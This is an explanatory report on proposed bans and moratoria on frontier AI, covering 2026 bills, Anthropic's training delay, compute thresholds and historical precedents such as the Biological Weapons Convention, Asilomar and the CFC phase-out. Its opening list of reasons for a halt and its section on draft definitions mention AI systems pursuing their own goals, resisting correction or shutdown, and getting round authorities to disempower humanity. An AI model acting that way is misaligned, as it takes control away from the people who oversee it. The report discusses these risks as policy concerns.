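# Proposed bans and moratoria on AI development: grounds, precedents, scenarios and the developers' response

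## What a ban, a moratorium or a pause on AI would stop

Proposals to stop the development of artificial intelligence (AI) range from a single company's voluntary delay of a few weeks to a permanent ban by treaty. Most concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as those behind OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. Others concern superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed people at nearly all cognitive tasks and by most accounts does not exist yet. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when an open letter called for AI laboratories to stop training stronger models for six months. By the autumn of 2026, legislators in Washington and London had included it in draft laws.

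People who want a halt give quite different reasons for it:

- People may lose control of AI systems that act on goals of their own and resist correction or shutdown.
- Criminals, terrorists or governments may misuse a capable model, for instance to design a biological weapon.
- A few companies, or one government, may gain power that nobody else can check.
- Employers may replace workers with AI faster than those workers can find other jobs.
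- Data centres, the buildings that house the chips on which AI runs, use large amounts of electricity and water and may raise bills for the people who live near them.
- Building minds that could replace people offends against human dignity, and nobody has asked the public for its consent.
- AI systems might themselves be able to suffer, and developers could cause that suffering on a vast scale before anyone recognised it.

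*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a September 2026 press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, mainly cites loss of control, biological weapons and the power of "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs." An earlier Sanders bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), puts more emphasis on jobs, electricity bills and the environment. The choice of halt depends on the reason for it. A rule that only keeps finished models off the market would do little for someone who fears loss of control, while concern about the local water supply is no reason to stop a training run on chips that are already in place.

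### Ban, moratorium, pause and pacing

In everyday use these words overlap. How long a halt lasts, and what ends it, is the clearest way to tell them apart.

| Term | How long it lasts | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | No end date | A change in the law or treaty |
| Moratorium | A set time, or until a stated condition is met | The date arrives, or the authority finds that the condition holds |
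| Pause | Temporary, often weeks or months | Often the developer's own decision |
| Pacing | As long as the policy stands | A change of policy; development continues throughout, only more slowly |

A single bill can combine a ban with a moratorium. Sen. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Rep. Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a prohibition on superintelligence and a "pause" on advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has set rules for reviewing models. The pause is in effect a moratorium, because an authority would impose it and a stated condition would end it. The prohibition has no such condition. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) points out that Congress would have to act again to reverse it.

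The line between a ban and a moratorium is less firm than it looks in the table, because a moratorium can amount to a ban if the condition for ending it is hard or impossible to meet. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group that began in the Netherlands, proposes to halt the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, until developers know how to build them safely and under democratic control. The group concedes that there may be no way to make such systems do what people intend, in which case it would never allow the training. Under the data-centre bill in the U.S. Congress, building could resume only after Congress had passed laws on product review, job losses, power bills and several other matters, and one of those laws had expressly ended the moratorium. This moratorium would be hardly easier to end than an outright ban, which Congress can repeal whenever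 it has the votes.

In November 2026, Anthropic paused work on its next model by delaying pretraining, the main stage of making a model, until at least January, according to Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. No authority required the delay, and the company alone decides when it ends. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted it and that Anthropic would extend it if progress by January was unsatisfactory, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account of his plan.

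Amodei had called for pacing in an essay that September, urging companies to slow down because their models' abilities were growing faster than the safeguards, according to White in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. Pacing can mean repeated short waits or a ceiling that rises over time. In November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed something like a ceiling, with flexible limits on how far a superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, as described in UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). For somebody who thinks superintelligence should never exist, the only benefit of pacing is more time.

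In the US Congress, "moratorium" can also mean a pause on regulating AI rather than on developing it. H.R. 5388 (Congress Docket, *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act*, 2025) would establish a "temporary moratorium" on certain state laws that restrict AI. Lawyers call it preemption when a national law or order prevents states from making or enforcing their own rules. A headline about an "AI moratorium" may refer to either kind of pause.

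### Why chips and training runs are the usual targets

A developer makes a frontier model in stages. During pretraining, thousands of specialised chips run together for weeks or months while the model learns from a huge body of text and other data. This produces the model's weights, a very large set of numbers. Further training turns this raw model into an assistant, or into an agent that carries out tasks on a computer. The developer can then copy the weights and run the model for millions of users. Pretraining is the most expensive and time-consuming stage, according to UA.News, and it needs a great many chips at once, which makes it hard to hide and comparatively simple to forbid.

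The usual measure of a training run is its training compute, the total arithmetic that goes into the model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of them a single addition or multiplication. To estimate it, one multiplies the number of chips by the speed of each chip and by the length of the run. Take 10,000 chips, each doing an effective 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, for 90 days, which is 7,776,000 seconds:

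10,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × 7,776,000 ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The figure is called "effective" because it accounts for the time chips spend waiting for data from memory or from one another, so it is lower than a chip's top speed.

According to Landes, the moratorium in the Sanders and Casar bill would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The 10,000 chips above would pass that threshold after 29 days. Another bill in the U.S. Congress, meant to give lawmakers test results on AI systems, sets the threshold for an advanced system at 10²⁶ operations. A developer would need about 32,000 of the same chips to reach that threshold in 90 days.

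A compute cap, meaning a legal limit on training compute or on the number of chips in one place, is easier to check than a rule about what models can do. An inspector can add up chips and days before a training run begins, but nobody can test a model's abilities until the model exists. Chips are also physical goods that few firms can make. PauseAI argues that this highly centralised supply chain makes worldwide oversight possible, and lists ways to check compliance: tracking chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and chip factories, and rewarding whistleblowers.

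But compute is only an indirect measure of danger. As chips improve and researchers find more efficient methods, the same capability costs less, so a cap fixed at 10²⁵ allows stronger models every year. PauseAI expects that it may one day be possible to train a potentially superintelligent model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on consumer hardware. Its proposed halt therefore also covers any model that has more than 10¹² parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) or that its developer can expect to be more capable than GPT-4. Amodei has considered limits on both compute and capability for a US law. According to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the longer Chinese edition of the article on his essay, he prefers to forbid the training and deployment of models that reach a given level of capability without matching safeguards, and would let a regulator set the level.

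### What can be halted

A limit on training runs prevents developers from training new models above the limit but leaves older ones in use. Anthropic's delay is narrow because it covers only the pretraining of a single model. The company continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would recover some of the lost time, UA.News reports. The wider worry is an overhang. If training stops while factories keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods, the first run after the halt could produce a sudden jump in capability.

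A developer can also keep a new model out of AI research. This addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build more capable successors in a loop that may speed up. Claude already writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems, according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic now bars any newly trained model that advances the frontier from work on future models for 14 days, with an exemption for safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. Training and sales could continue while people studied the model. Such a rule is hard to police from outside, because customs checks and power readings can't show which model an engineer used. Amodei's plan therefore includes independent audits and evaluators who work inside the companies, as summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders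 call for limits* (2026).

Public release is the easiest thing to stop, and developers have withheld models themselves. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an opinion piece in Persuasion, recounts that Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release in April 2026 because it could carry out cyberattacks. Withholding a model keeps it from most people who would misuse it, but the developer can still use it internally, and a thief can still steal the weights. The Sanders and Casar bill would therefore forbid both internal and external deployment of the systems it bans.

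A halt on the research itself would be wider still. Under the same bill, nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of six "precursor" traits, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). One of those traits is the ability to automate AI research or greatly accelerate it. Reason, a libertarian magazine that opposes the bill, notes that the sponsors themselves say current models can automate research, so the ban would cover AI already in use. PauseAI also suggests limits on publishing new training methods. A research halt is probably the hardest to enforce, because a method can fit in a short paper and its inventor may not know beforehand what others will build with it.

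How much research a ban on superintelligence would stop depends on the definition, and the drafts differ. The summary by Sanders and Casar covers a system that matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. It also covers a system that can plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The British bill of the same month defines a superintelligence as an AI system that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A model that equalled a good professional in many fields might meet the American definition but fall well short of the British one.

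The last of the usual targets is data centre construction. The bill in the U.S. Congress would stop the construction and upgrading of any site that serves AI at scale, and of any site above 20 megawatts with liquid cooling or very dense racks of equipment, whatever its purpose. This would hold back the growth of computing power, but existing sites could keep running, and a laboratory could go on training models with the chips it has.

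### Who can impose a halt

A developer can act fastest because it needs nobody's agreement, but competition makes acting alone difficult. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart, Freedom Bunker reports. Several developers have also promised to stop or delay if a stated danger appears before safeguards are ready. Sen. Bernie Sanders's office quotes such promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and accuses all three of failing to back them up. If rivals agreed to slow down, competition authorities might treat the agreement as a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal, according to UA.News.

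A state can bind every developer on its territory and punish those who disobey. Sanders and Casar propose penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for firms. A government may not need a new law. Persuasion recounts that in 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from two Anthropic models, which forced the company to disable both. But a state cannot stop work in another country, and Amodei estimates that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to twelve months or less in most cases.

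This explains the interest in treaties. PauseAI wants all members of the United Nations to sign one, with an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, to approve large training runs. The verification methods it lists, such as chip tracking and inspections, would let each party check that the others comply. A commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, instead proposes that Britain prohibit superintelligence at home first and then gather a coalition of states. Both approaches conflict with the current American position. On 19 November 2026 President Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026).

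### The law as of December 2026

No country had enacted a ban on developing superintelligence by early December 2026. Landes notes that the Sanders and Casar bill was in committee in both houses of Congress in November. The British bill is a private member's bill, introduced by an individual legislator rather than the government. In *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, Figueiredo (2026) judged it unlikely to become law.

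On 4 November the council of Bloomington, Indiana, went further than any national legislature by passing an ordinance against distributing or deploying superintelligence within the city. Judging by the wording in RedState's *Bloomington Drew a Line for Superintelligent AI. Now Try Enforcing It* (2026), the ordinance does not forbid developing it. Dave Rollo, the council member who wrote the ordinance, accepts that the city cannot enforce it at present because experts disagree about where the threshold for superintelligence lies. He hopes that hundreds of other cities will copy it and push state and national lawmakers to act, according to IPM's *Mocked city council ‘superintelligence’ ban aims to spur action elsewhere* (2026).

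## Weapons and laboratory research that were banned or paused, 1963 to 2024

Governments have banned several kinds of weapon since 1963, and biologists have voluntarily stopped experiments more than once. People who want AI development halted cite these cases as evidence that it can be done, while their opponents draw the opposite conclusion from some of them. The strength of either argument depends largely on details that accounts often omit, such as how anyone could have detected violations.

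### Nuclear tests and blinding lasers

In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which forbids nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Scientists had found fallout from tests in milk and in children's teeth, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers the year before. The treaty has no inspectors, so each side relied on its own satellites, aircraft and instruments, which could detect an open-air explosion from far away. Underground tests were harder to tell from earthquakes, and the two sides could not agree on inspections, so they left those tests out of the treaty. The three powers complied and continued testing underground. France and China never signed, and tested in the open air until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

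The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 covers underground explosions too. By 2024 it had not entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires had not ratified it. Its worldwide sensor network operates anyway, and detected all six of North Korea's tests between 2006 and 2017. No other state openly tested a nuclear weapon between 1999 and 2024.

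The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon that hardly any army had deployed. It covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and leaves armies free to use lasers for measuring distances, guiding bombs or dazzling. The International Committee of the Red Cross had campaigned for the ban while the United States and China, among others, were developing such weapons. The protocol has no inspectors, so a breach would be discovered mainly through the injuries it caused. No army is known to have regularly used a blinding laser since, but armies gave up little because they have many other ways to disable a soldier.

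### The Biological Weapons Convention and the programme that broke it

The United States gave up biological weapons before any treaty required it to. In November 1969 President Nixon ended offensive research on them and promised to destroy the stockpiles, while under pressure over the use of tear gas and defoliants in Vietnam, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, puts the programme's production capacity at 650 tons of agent a month. The country still had its nuclear weapons, so it lost little of its power to deter an attack.

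The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and entered into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, and to destroy any they have. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), reports 189 member states. The purpose of a stock of germs determines whether it is legal. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, although the same steel tanks can be used for both.

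The treaty does not provide for inspections. A state that suspects a breach can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the Soviet Union was one of five countries with a veto there. Members also exchange yearly declarations about their civilian work in biology. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Armes biologiques* (2026) describes these declarations as voluntary.

The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the beginning. According to Davis, its leaders could not believe that the Americans had disarmed, and regarded the agreement as worthless. In 1973 and 1974 they set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made drugs and vaccines as a cover for weapons work. Civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any of its 52 sites. At its height Biopreparat probably employed at least 50,000 people, with another 15,000 or so at the defence ministry's own plants. Its scientists genetically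 engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics. Before 1985 the Soviet Union had missiles ready to carry plague.

Western governments missed nearly all of this for some fifteen years. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, yet that year a senior British official still called the biological threat "nebulous". Davis blames the governments, which had closed intelligence desks and moved their specialists to other work after 1969. The breakthrough came from two senior defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes and left in 1989, and another official who left in 1992. British and American experts first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed since the treaty began and was still active, as *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases* recounts. Iraq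 also secretly built a biological arsenal and, by its own account, had filled 25 missile warheads by the end of 1990.

Diplomats then spent years drafting a system of inspections, which the United States rejected in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. In September 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported that a working group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations, which are due to cover compliance and verification. Without inspections, states that obey the rules also have no accepted way to clear themselves of accusations. In April 2026 Dmitry Medvedev, deputy head of Russia's Security Council, accused the United States and NATO of breaching the convention through more than 300 laboratories abroad. La Nouvelle Tribune noted that he offered no documents,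 and no inspectorate exists to investigate the claim.

### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, planned to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in animals, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught a summer course she attended, feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer. Mertz dropped the plan and Berg suspended the work, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025).

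Two years later Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), showed that bacteria easily copy recombined DNA. Other laboratories asked for their plasmids, the small rings of DNA that carry new genes into a cell. Time's *DOOMSDAY* recounts that Berg was shocked that some of the requests came from scientists planning the kind of tumour-virus experiment he had given up.

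On 26 July 1974 Berg and ten others, Cohen and Boyer among them, published a letter in the journal *Science*. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment:

- Giving bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, where they did not already have it.
- Joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or other cells.

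The deferral was to last until scientists had better assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. The signatories advised caution, but not a halt, for experiments that put other animal DNA into bacteria. They conceded that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile research would suffer.

Nobody inspected laboratories, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, scientists everywhere observed the pause. The field was small, and its members depended on one another for materials. Boyer's laboratory, for instance, was a major source of the enzyme that most of them used to cut DNA. The pause was also short. In February 1975, seven months after the letter, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether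 to end it.

Participants at the Asilomar conference agreed that most recombinant DNA research should resume. *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principle that precautions should match the estimated risk and be strictest at the start. A few experiments stayed off limits, including cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs and cloning toxin genes. The organisers had kept the agenda narrow. David Baltimore opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of military uses and the genetic engineering of people, and the committee did not invite a biologist who wanted to discuss who would control the technology.

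The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into guidelines in 1976. These set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice (P1) to airlocks and showers on leaving (P4). They also required weakened bacteria for riskier work. At the middle of three biological levels, no more than one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. Congress passed no law on the subject. The NIH paid for most of the research and could withhold its money, but it had no such power over private companies.

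Stanford applied for a patent on the Cohen and Boyer method in November 1974, during the pause, and in April 1976 Boyer co-founded Genentech to make drugs with it. By then several groups were racing to clone the insulin gene. In early 1977 a researcher at UCSF used a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi recounts that the researcher's group discovered the breach on 4 February, kept working with the clones for some weeks and later destroyed them. The public learned of the breach only through rumours and a reporter's enquiries.

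Cloning the natural human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory, so Genentech had chemists build an artificial one, which the guidelines did not cover. The company had bacteria making insulin by September 1978, and the NIH began to relax the rules a few months later. Within a few years researchers had concluded that the danger was minimal. The pause held, but it applied to only a few experiments for a matter of months, before most of the money had arrived.

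### Viruses, embryos and mirror life

In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious. Biologists call this gain-of-function research. Two teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets in 2011, and earlier in 2014 federal laboratories had mishandled live anthrax and bird flu. Officials enforced the pause through grants, so it did not bind privately funded or foreign laboratories, and the NIH exempted some projects. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a system for reviewing such proposals. The definition of gain-of-function remained in dispute, and scientists and politicians later argued over whether coronavirus work in Wuhan, partly paid for with American grants, should have fallen under the rules.

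The halt on heritable gene editing, changing an embryo's DNA in ways that its descendants would inherit, began as a consensus among scientists. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit called the practice irresponsible, at least until it was safe and had broad public support. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose DNA he had edited when they were embryos. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. In 2019 eighteen scientists and ethicists, including Paul Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium. Many countries forbid the practice under their own laws, but governments have not agreed on a global halt. He Jiankui's experiment came to light largely because he wanted credit for it, and a clinic that wanted only paying customers would have had good reason to keep quiet.

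The warning against mirror life came earlier in a technology's development than any of these. The proteins and DNA of every known organism have a particular handedness, like a left or right glove. A mirror bacterium would be made of mirror images of these molecules, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it. In December 2024, 38 scientists writing in *Science* asked researchers not to make one, and funders not to pay for it, unless new evidence showed that it would be safe. Some of them had been working towards mirror cells. The group thought the technology was at least ten years away and saw no need to stop work on mirror-image molecules for medicines. Their request is not legally binding, and nobody has yet been able to make a mirror bacterium.

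### The halts that few people remember

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, argues in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) that people underestimate how often societies have held back from developing a technology. Projects cancelled on paper get less attention than weapons that were built, so the famous cases are a poor sample. He points to radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and to the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states started or considered, most of which they dropped. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases, though he says many need further study.

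The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* at AI Impacts, Katja Grace's research group, uses a stricter test. It looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but left it alone because of harm to others. That excludes projects that were merely too expensive. It might also exclude much of the 1974 research pause, since Berg and his colleagues were partly afraid for their own health. An AI developer who expected to die in a catastrophe along with everyone else would also be acting out of self-interest by stopping.

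Both collections correct one bias but introduce another, since researchers who look for restraint will find it. Without a count of the tempting technologies that people pursued, 160 examples can't show how often restraint happens. Motives are also hard to establish. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars in America to buyers who thought petrol engines more masculine, but poor batteries would explain it just as well. He replies that historians also make the opposite error, because they tend to assume that an abandoned technology could never have worked. Secrecy can also hide a ban's failure. A survey of successful bans written in 1985 would probably have included the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating at the time.

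### Frontier AI on the same scale

Five features help to explain why some of these halts held better than others.

| Case | Can rules define it clearly? | Is a breach easy to see? | Value given up | Who could do it | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-air nuclear tests | Yes | Yes, from far away | Low | A few states | Underground tests |
| Biological weapons | Only by purpose | No | Low for nuclear powers | Dozens of states | Nuclear and conventional weapons |
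| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Yes, two listed types | Mostly to colleagues | Low, for some months | A small set of laboratories | Other experiments |
| Blinding lasers | Mostly | Only after use | Low | Many armies | Other weapons |
| Gain-of-function research | Disputed | In grant applications | Moderate | Specialist laboratories | Safer virus studies, in part |
| Heritable gene editing | Yes | Rarely | Low so far | Many skilled laboratories | Embryo screening, usually |
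| Mirror life | Yes | Probably not | Low and uncertain | Nobody yet | Mirror-image molecules |
| Frontier AI | By compute yes, by danger no | Large training runs yes, research no | Very high | A few companies for now | Existing and specialised models, in part |

Frontier AI compares worst with these precedents on commercial value, because companies earn money from every generation of models and spend it on the next. Maas notes that past restraint came more easily where a project was far from completion and had nothing to sell in the meantime, which is true of mirror life but not of AI. Existing models are also a weaker substitute than they look. They could still deliver many of the benefits, but they would not reassure a government that feared a rival was secretly training a stronger model.

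A regulator can define a limit on AI by counting chips and operations, much as the signatories of 1974 could list two types of experiment. But *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that nobody knows how to measure whether a system could drive dangerous AI development on its own. Regulators may therefore recognise that threshold only after somebody has crossed it.

The conditions that most favour a ban on AI development are the small number of actors and, for now, the difficulty of hiding a breach. A large pretraining run is harder to hide than a biological weapons factory. Both advantages may be temporary. According to *The Closing Window*, the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and companies continue to publish methods for spreading a training run over many sites. Lawful work can also hide a breach, as it did at Biopreparat. From outside, a data centre running models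 for customers looks much like one training a banned model.

Advocates of a halt often cite Asilomar. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* treats it as a model for shaping AI before AI shapes people. A speaker at the meeting's fiftieth anniversary called it a "mythical sort of event" that people invoke in all sorts of ways (Michigan Public, 2025). Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees its legacy in the idea that scientists should regulate themselves, which also suits companies that would rather write their own rules. Asilomar is a weak precedent for stopping AI. Berg's colleagues depended largely on one public funder, whereas AI developers answer to investors and customers. The biologists could also agree to end their pause because they already had laboratories built to contain dangerous germs and expected to develop weakened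 bacteria that would die outside them, safeguards for which AI developers have no agreed equivalent.

Biopreparat, the obvious example for sceptics, shows that a great power will cheat on a treaty nobody can check, but it is poor evidence against a treaty with inspections, which the convention never had. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) instead cites the Industrial Revolution, when England failed to stop its new machines from spreading abroad, and concludes that regulation is unlikely to block very rapid growth from AI. But England was trying to keep the machines to itself, which is closer to today's export controls on chips than to a halt that applies to everyone. The paper also accepts that regulation may delay AI's economic impact, which is all that most proposals for a pause are meant to do.

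PauseAI and others who want an inspectorate for AI borrow from nuclear arms control. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews research on this comparison, including lessons from the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under international control. One lesson is that rivals will not think a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. A worldwide halt on AI today would stop Chinese laboratories while they were still behind American ones. France, which was behind in nuclear weapons, and China, which had not yet tested its first bomb, both refused to sign the 1963 test ban.

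## Banned products and what their makers did, 1976 to 2021

Few companies lost much money when governments renounced biological weapons or biologists postponed their experiments. But a ban on a product already on sale threatens factories, jobs and profits, so its makers have good reason to resist it or to shape the rules. Chemical producers, seed companies, nuclear utilities, biotechnology firms and software sellers have all faced this threat, and their responses had much in common.

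### CFCs: the promise and the treaty

DuPont, an American chemical company, was the world's largest producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs release chlorine high in the atmosphere, where it destroys the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. DuPont replied that the science was too uncertain to act on. It helped pay for research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results, while a spokesman warned that industries connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans (Maxwell and Briscoe, *There's Money in the Air*, 1997).

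In June 1975 DuPont promised in a newspaper advertisement to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they endangered health. About two weeks later, a trade magazine quoted its chairman calling the ozone theory "utter nonsense", according to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace. The company's commitment was conditional, and DuPont kept the right to decide when the evidence was good enough.

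Johnson Wax, which bought CFCs for its spray cans, announced in 1975 that it would stop using them, before the US government banned them in most aerosols in 1978. DuPont lost a third of its CFC business, according to Smith (1998), while European producers went on selling CFCs for aerosols. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency proposed wider limits. DuPont then helped set up the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, which lobbied against the proposal. DuPont also argued that any further controls should be international.

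DuPont had already identified several possible substitutes, but they cost more, and customers would not pay extra while CFCs were legal. The company stopped spending on the substitutes in the early 1980s. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for a worldwide limit on CFC emissions and said that substitutes could be on sale in about five years, given the right incentives.

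Accounts of this change of mind differ. Maxwell and Briscoe emphasise profit, because CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade, whereas the substitutes were likely to sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them. Grist (2011) maintains that the American producers were responding to evidence of risk and that the availability of alternatives played no part. The timing of DuPont's spending suggests that both accounts are partly right. The company knew which chemicals might work before it backed a treaty, but it spent heavily on them only after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol, which cut CFC production by half and so guaranteed a market for substitutes. According to Smith, DuPont spent relatively little on developing substitutes until 1988. Falkner (2005) reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* that its budget rose to more than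 $30 million in 1988 and $45 million in 1989.

In February 1988 a group of senators urged DuPont to stop making CFCs. The company answered that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. The next month a scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within a week DuPont announced it would phase out CFCs entirely. Mack McFarland, a DuPont scientist, told Congress in 2007 that the company had acted "voluntarily and unilaterally" (*Statement of Mack McFarland, Ph.D*). But the announcement came nearly thirteen years after the promise, and Maxwell and Briscoe say DuPont's managers expected the panel's findings to bring stricter rules anyway. DuPont was still making some CFCs in 1995, and said it was doing so at the US government's request.

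The treaty and its later amendments eventually ended 99% of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). DuPont gained less from the change than it had hoped. Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited one family of substitutes that DuPont had planned to use to meet up to 40% of the old demand. Electronics makers began cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped cleaning them. Even so, DuPont could be flexible because CFCs made up only about 2% of its sales.

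### Genetically modified crops: a halt without a law

The European Union approved nine genetically modified (GM) crop varieties between 1994 and 1998, and then none from October 1998, according to Global Farmer Network, a group that supports such crops. No law ordered this halt, which made it what lawyers call a de facto moratorium. Howse and Horn (2009) describe it as a political decision by member states to withhold approvals until they had agreed on stricter rules. It was harder for a seed company to fight than an outright ban, because there was no statute to challenge and no set end date.

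The American, Canadian and Argentine governments backed the companies and complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. CORDIS reports that American industry groups estimated their lost exports at about $300 million a year. The EU resumed approvals in May 2004, after passing new rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients. In September 2006 a WTO panel ruled that the moratorium had caused "undue delay", according to ASIL's *The WTO Panel on the EC-Biotech Dispute Releases Its Final Report*. The moratorium had ended more than two years earlier, and the WTO does not award companies damages for past losses.

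The companies sold their seed elsewhere in the meantime. Farmers worldwide planted about 28 million hectares of GM crops in 1998 and about 81 million in 2004, mostly in North and South America. The Western Producer's *EU's GMO ban takes WTO hit* (2006) reported that, after an early version of the ruling, a canola industry official predicted Canadian GM canola would be back in Europe within a year. But legal approval did not create European demand for the crops. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, and a year later Monsanto, the largest GM seed company, withdrew most of its applications to grow new GM crops in the EU.

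Moving elsewhere works only while other markets stay open. According to UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, the United States complained in the WTO case that Europe's halt had also led some developing countries to restrict GM crops.

### German nuclear power: the price of a reversal

Unlike seed, a nuclear power station cannot be moved to another country. In 2010 the German government extended the working lives of the country's reactors by an average of twelve years (Clean Energy Wire, 2016). E.ON, one of the four companies that ran them, spent several hundred million euros to keep its plants running longer. After the accident at Fukushima in Japan in March 2011, the government ordered the oldest reactors offline for three months. That August, a new law permanently closed eight of the country's seventeen reactors and set 2022 as the deadline for closing the rest.

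E.ON's spending became a stranded investment, meaning money spent on plant that a ban makes unusable. The size of the loss depends on what else the plant can be used for, and a closed reactor has hardly any other use. If a company spends $10 billion on a site and can recover only $7 billion after a ban by selling or repurposing it, $3 billion is stranded.

The companies sued. They demanded €875 million for the three-month standstill, and their claims over the new law could have exceeded €15 billion, according to Clean Energy Wire. In December 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the law. Under German law, the state must pay for expropriation but normally not for limiting how owners may use their property (Wilhelm and Grittmann 2016). The judges treated the nuclear exit as a limit on use, but found that the state still owed the companies some compensation for electricity they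 had been promised in 2002 and could no longer generate, and for investments made in reliance on the 2010 extension.

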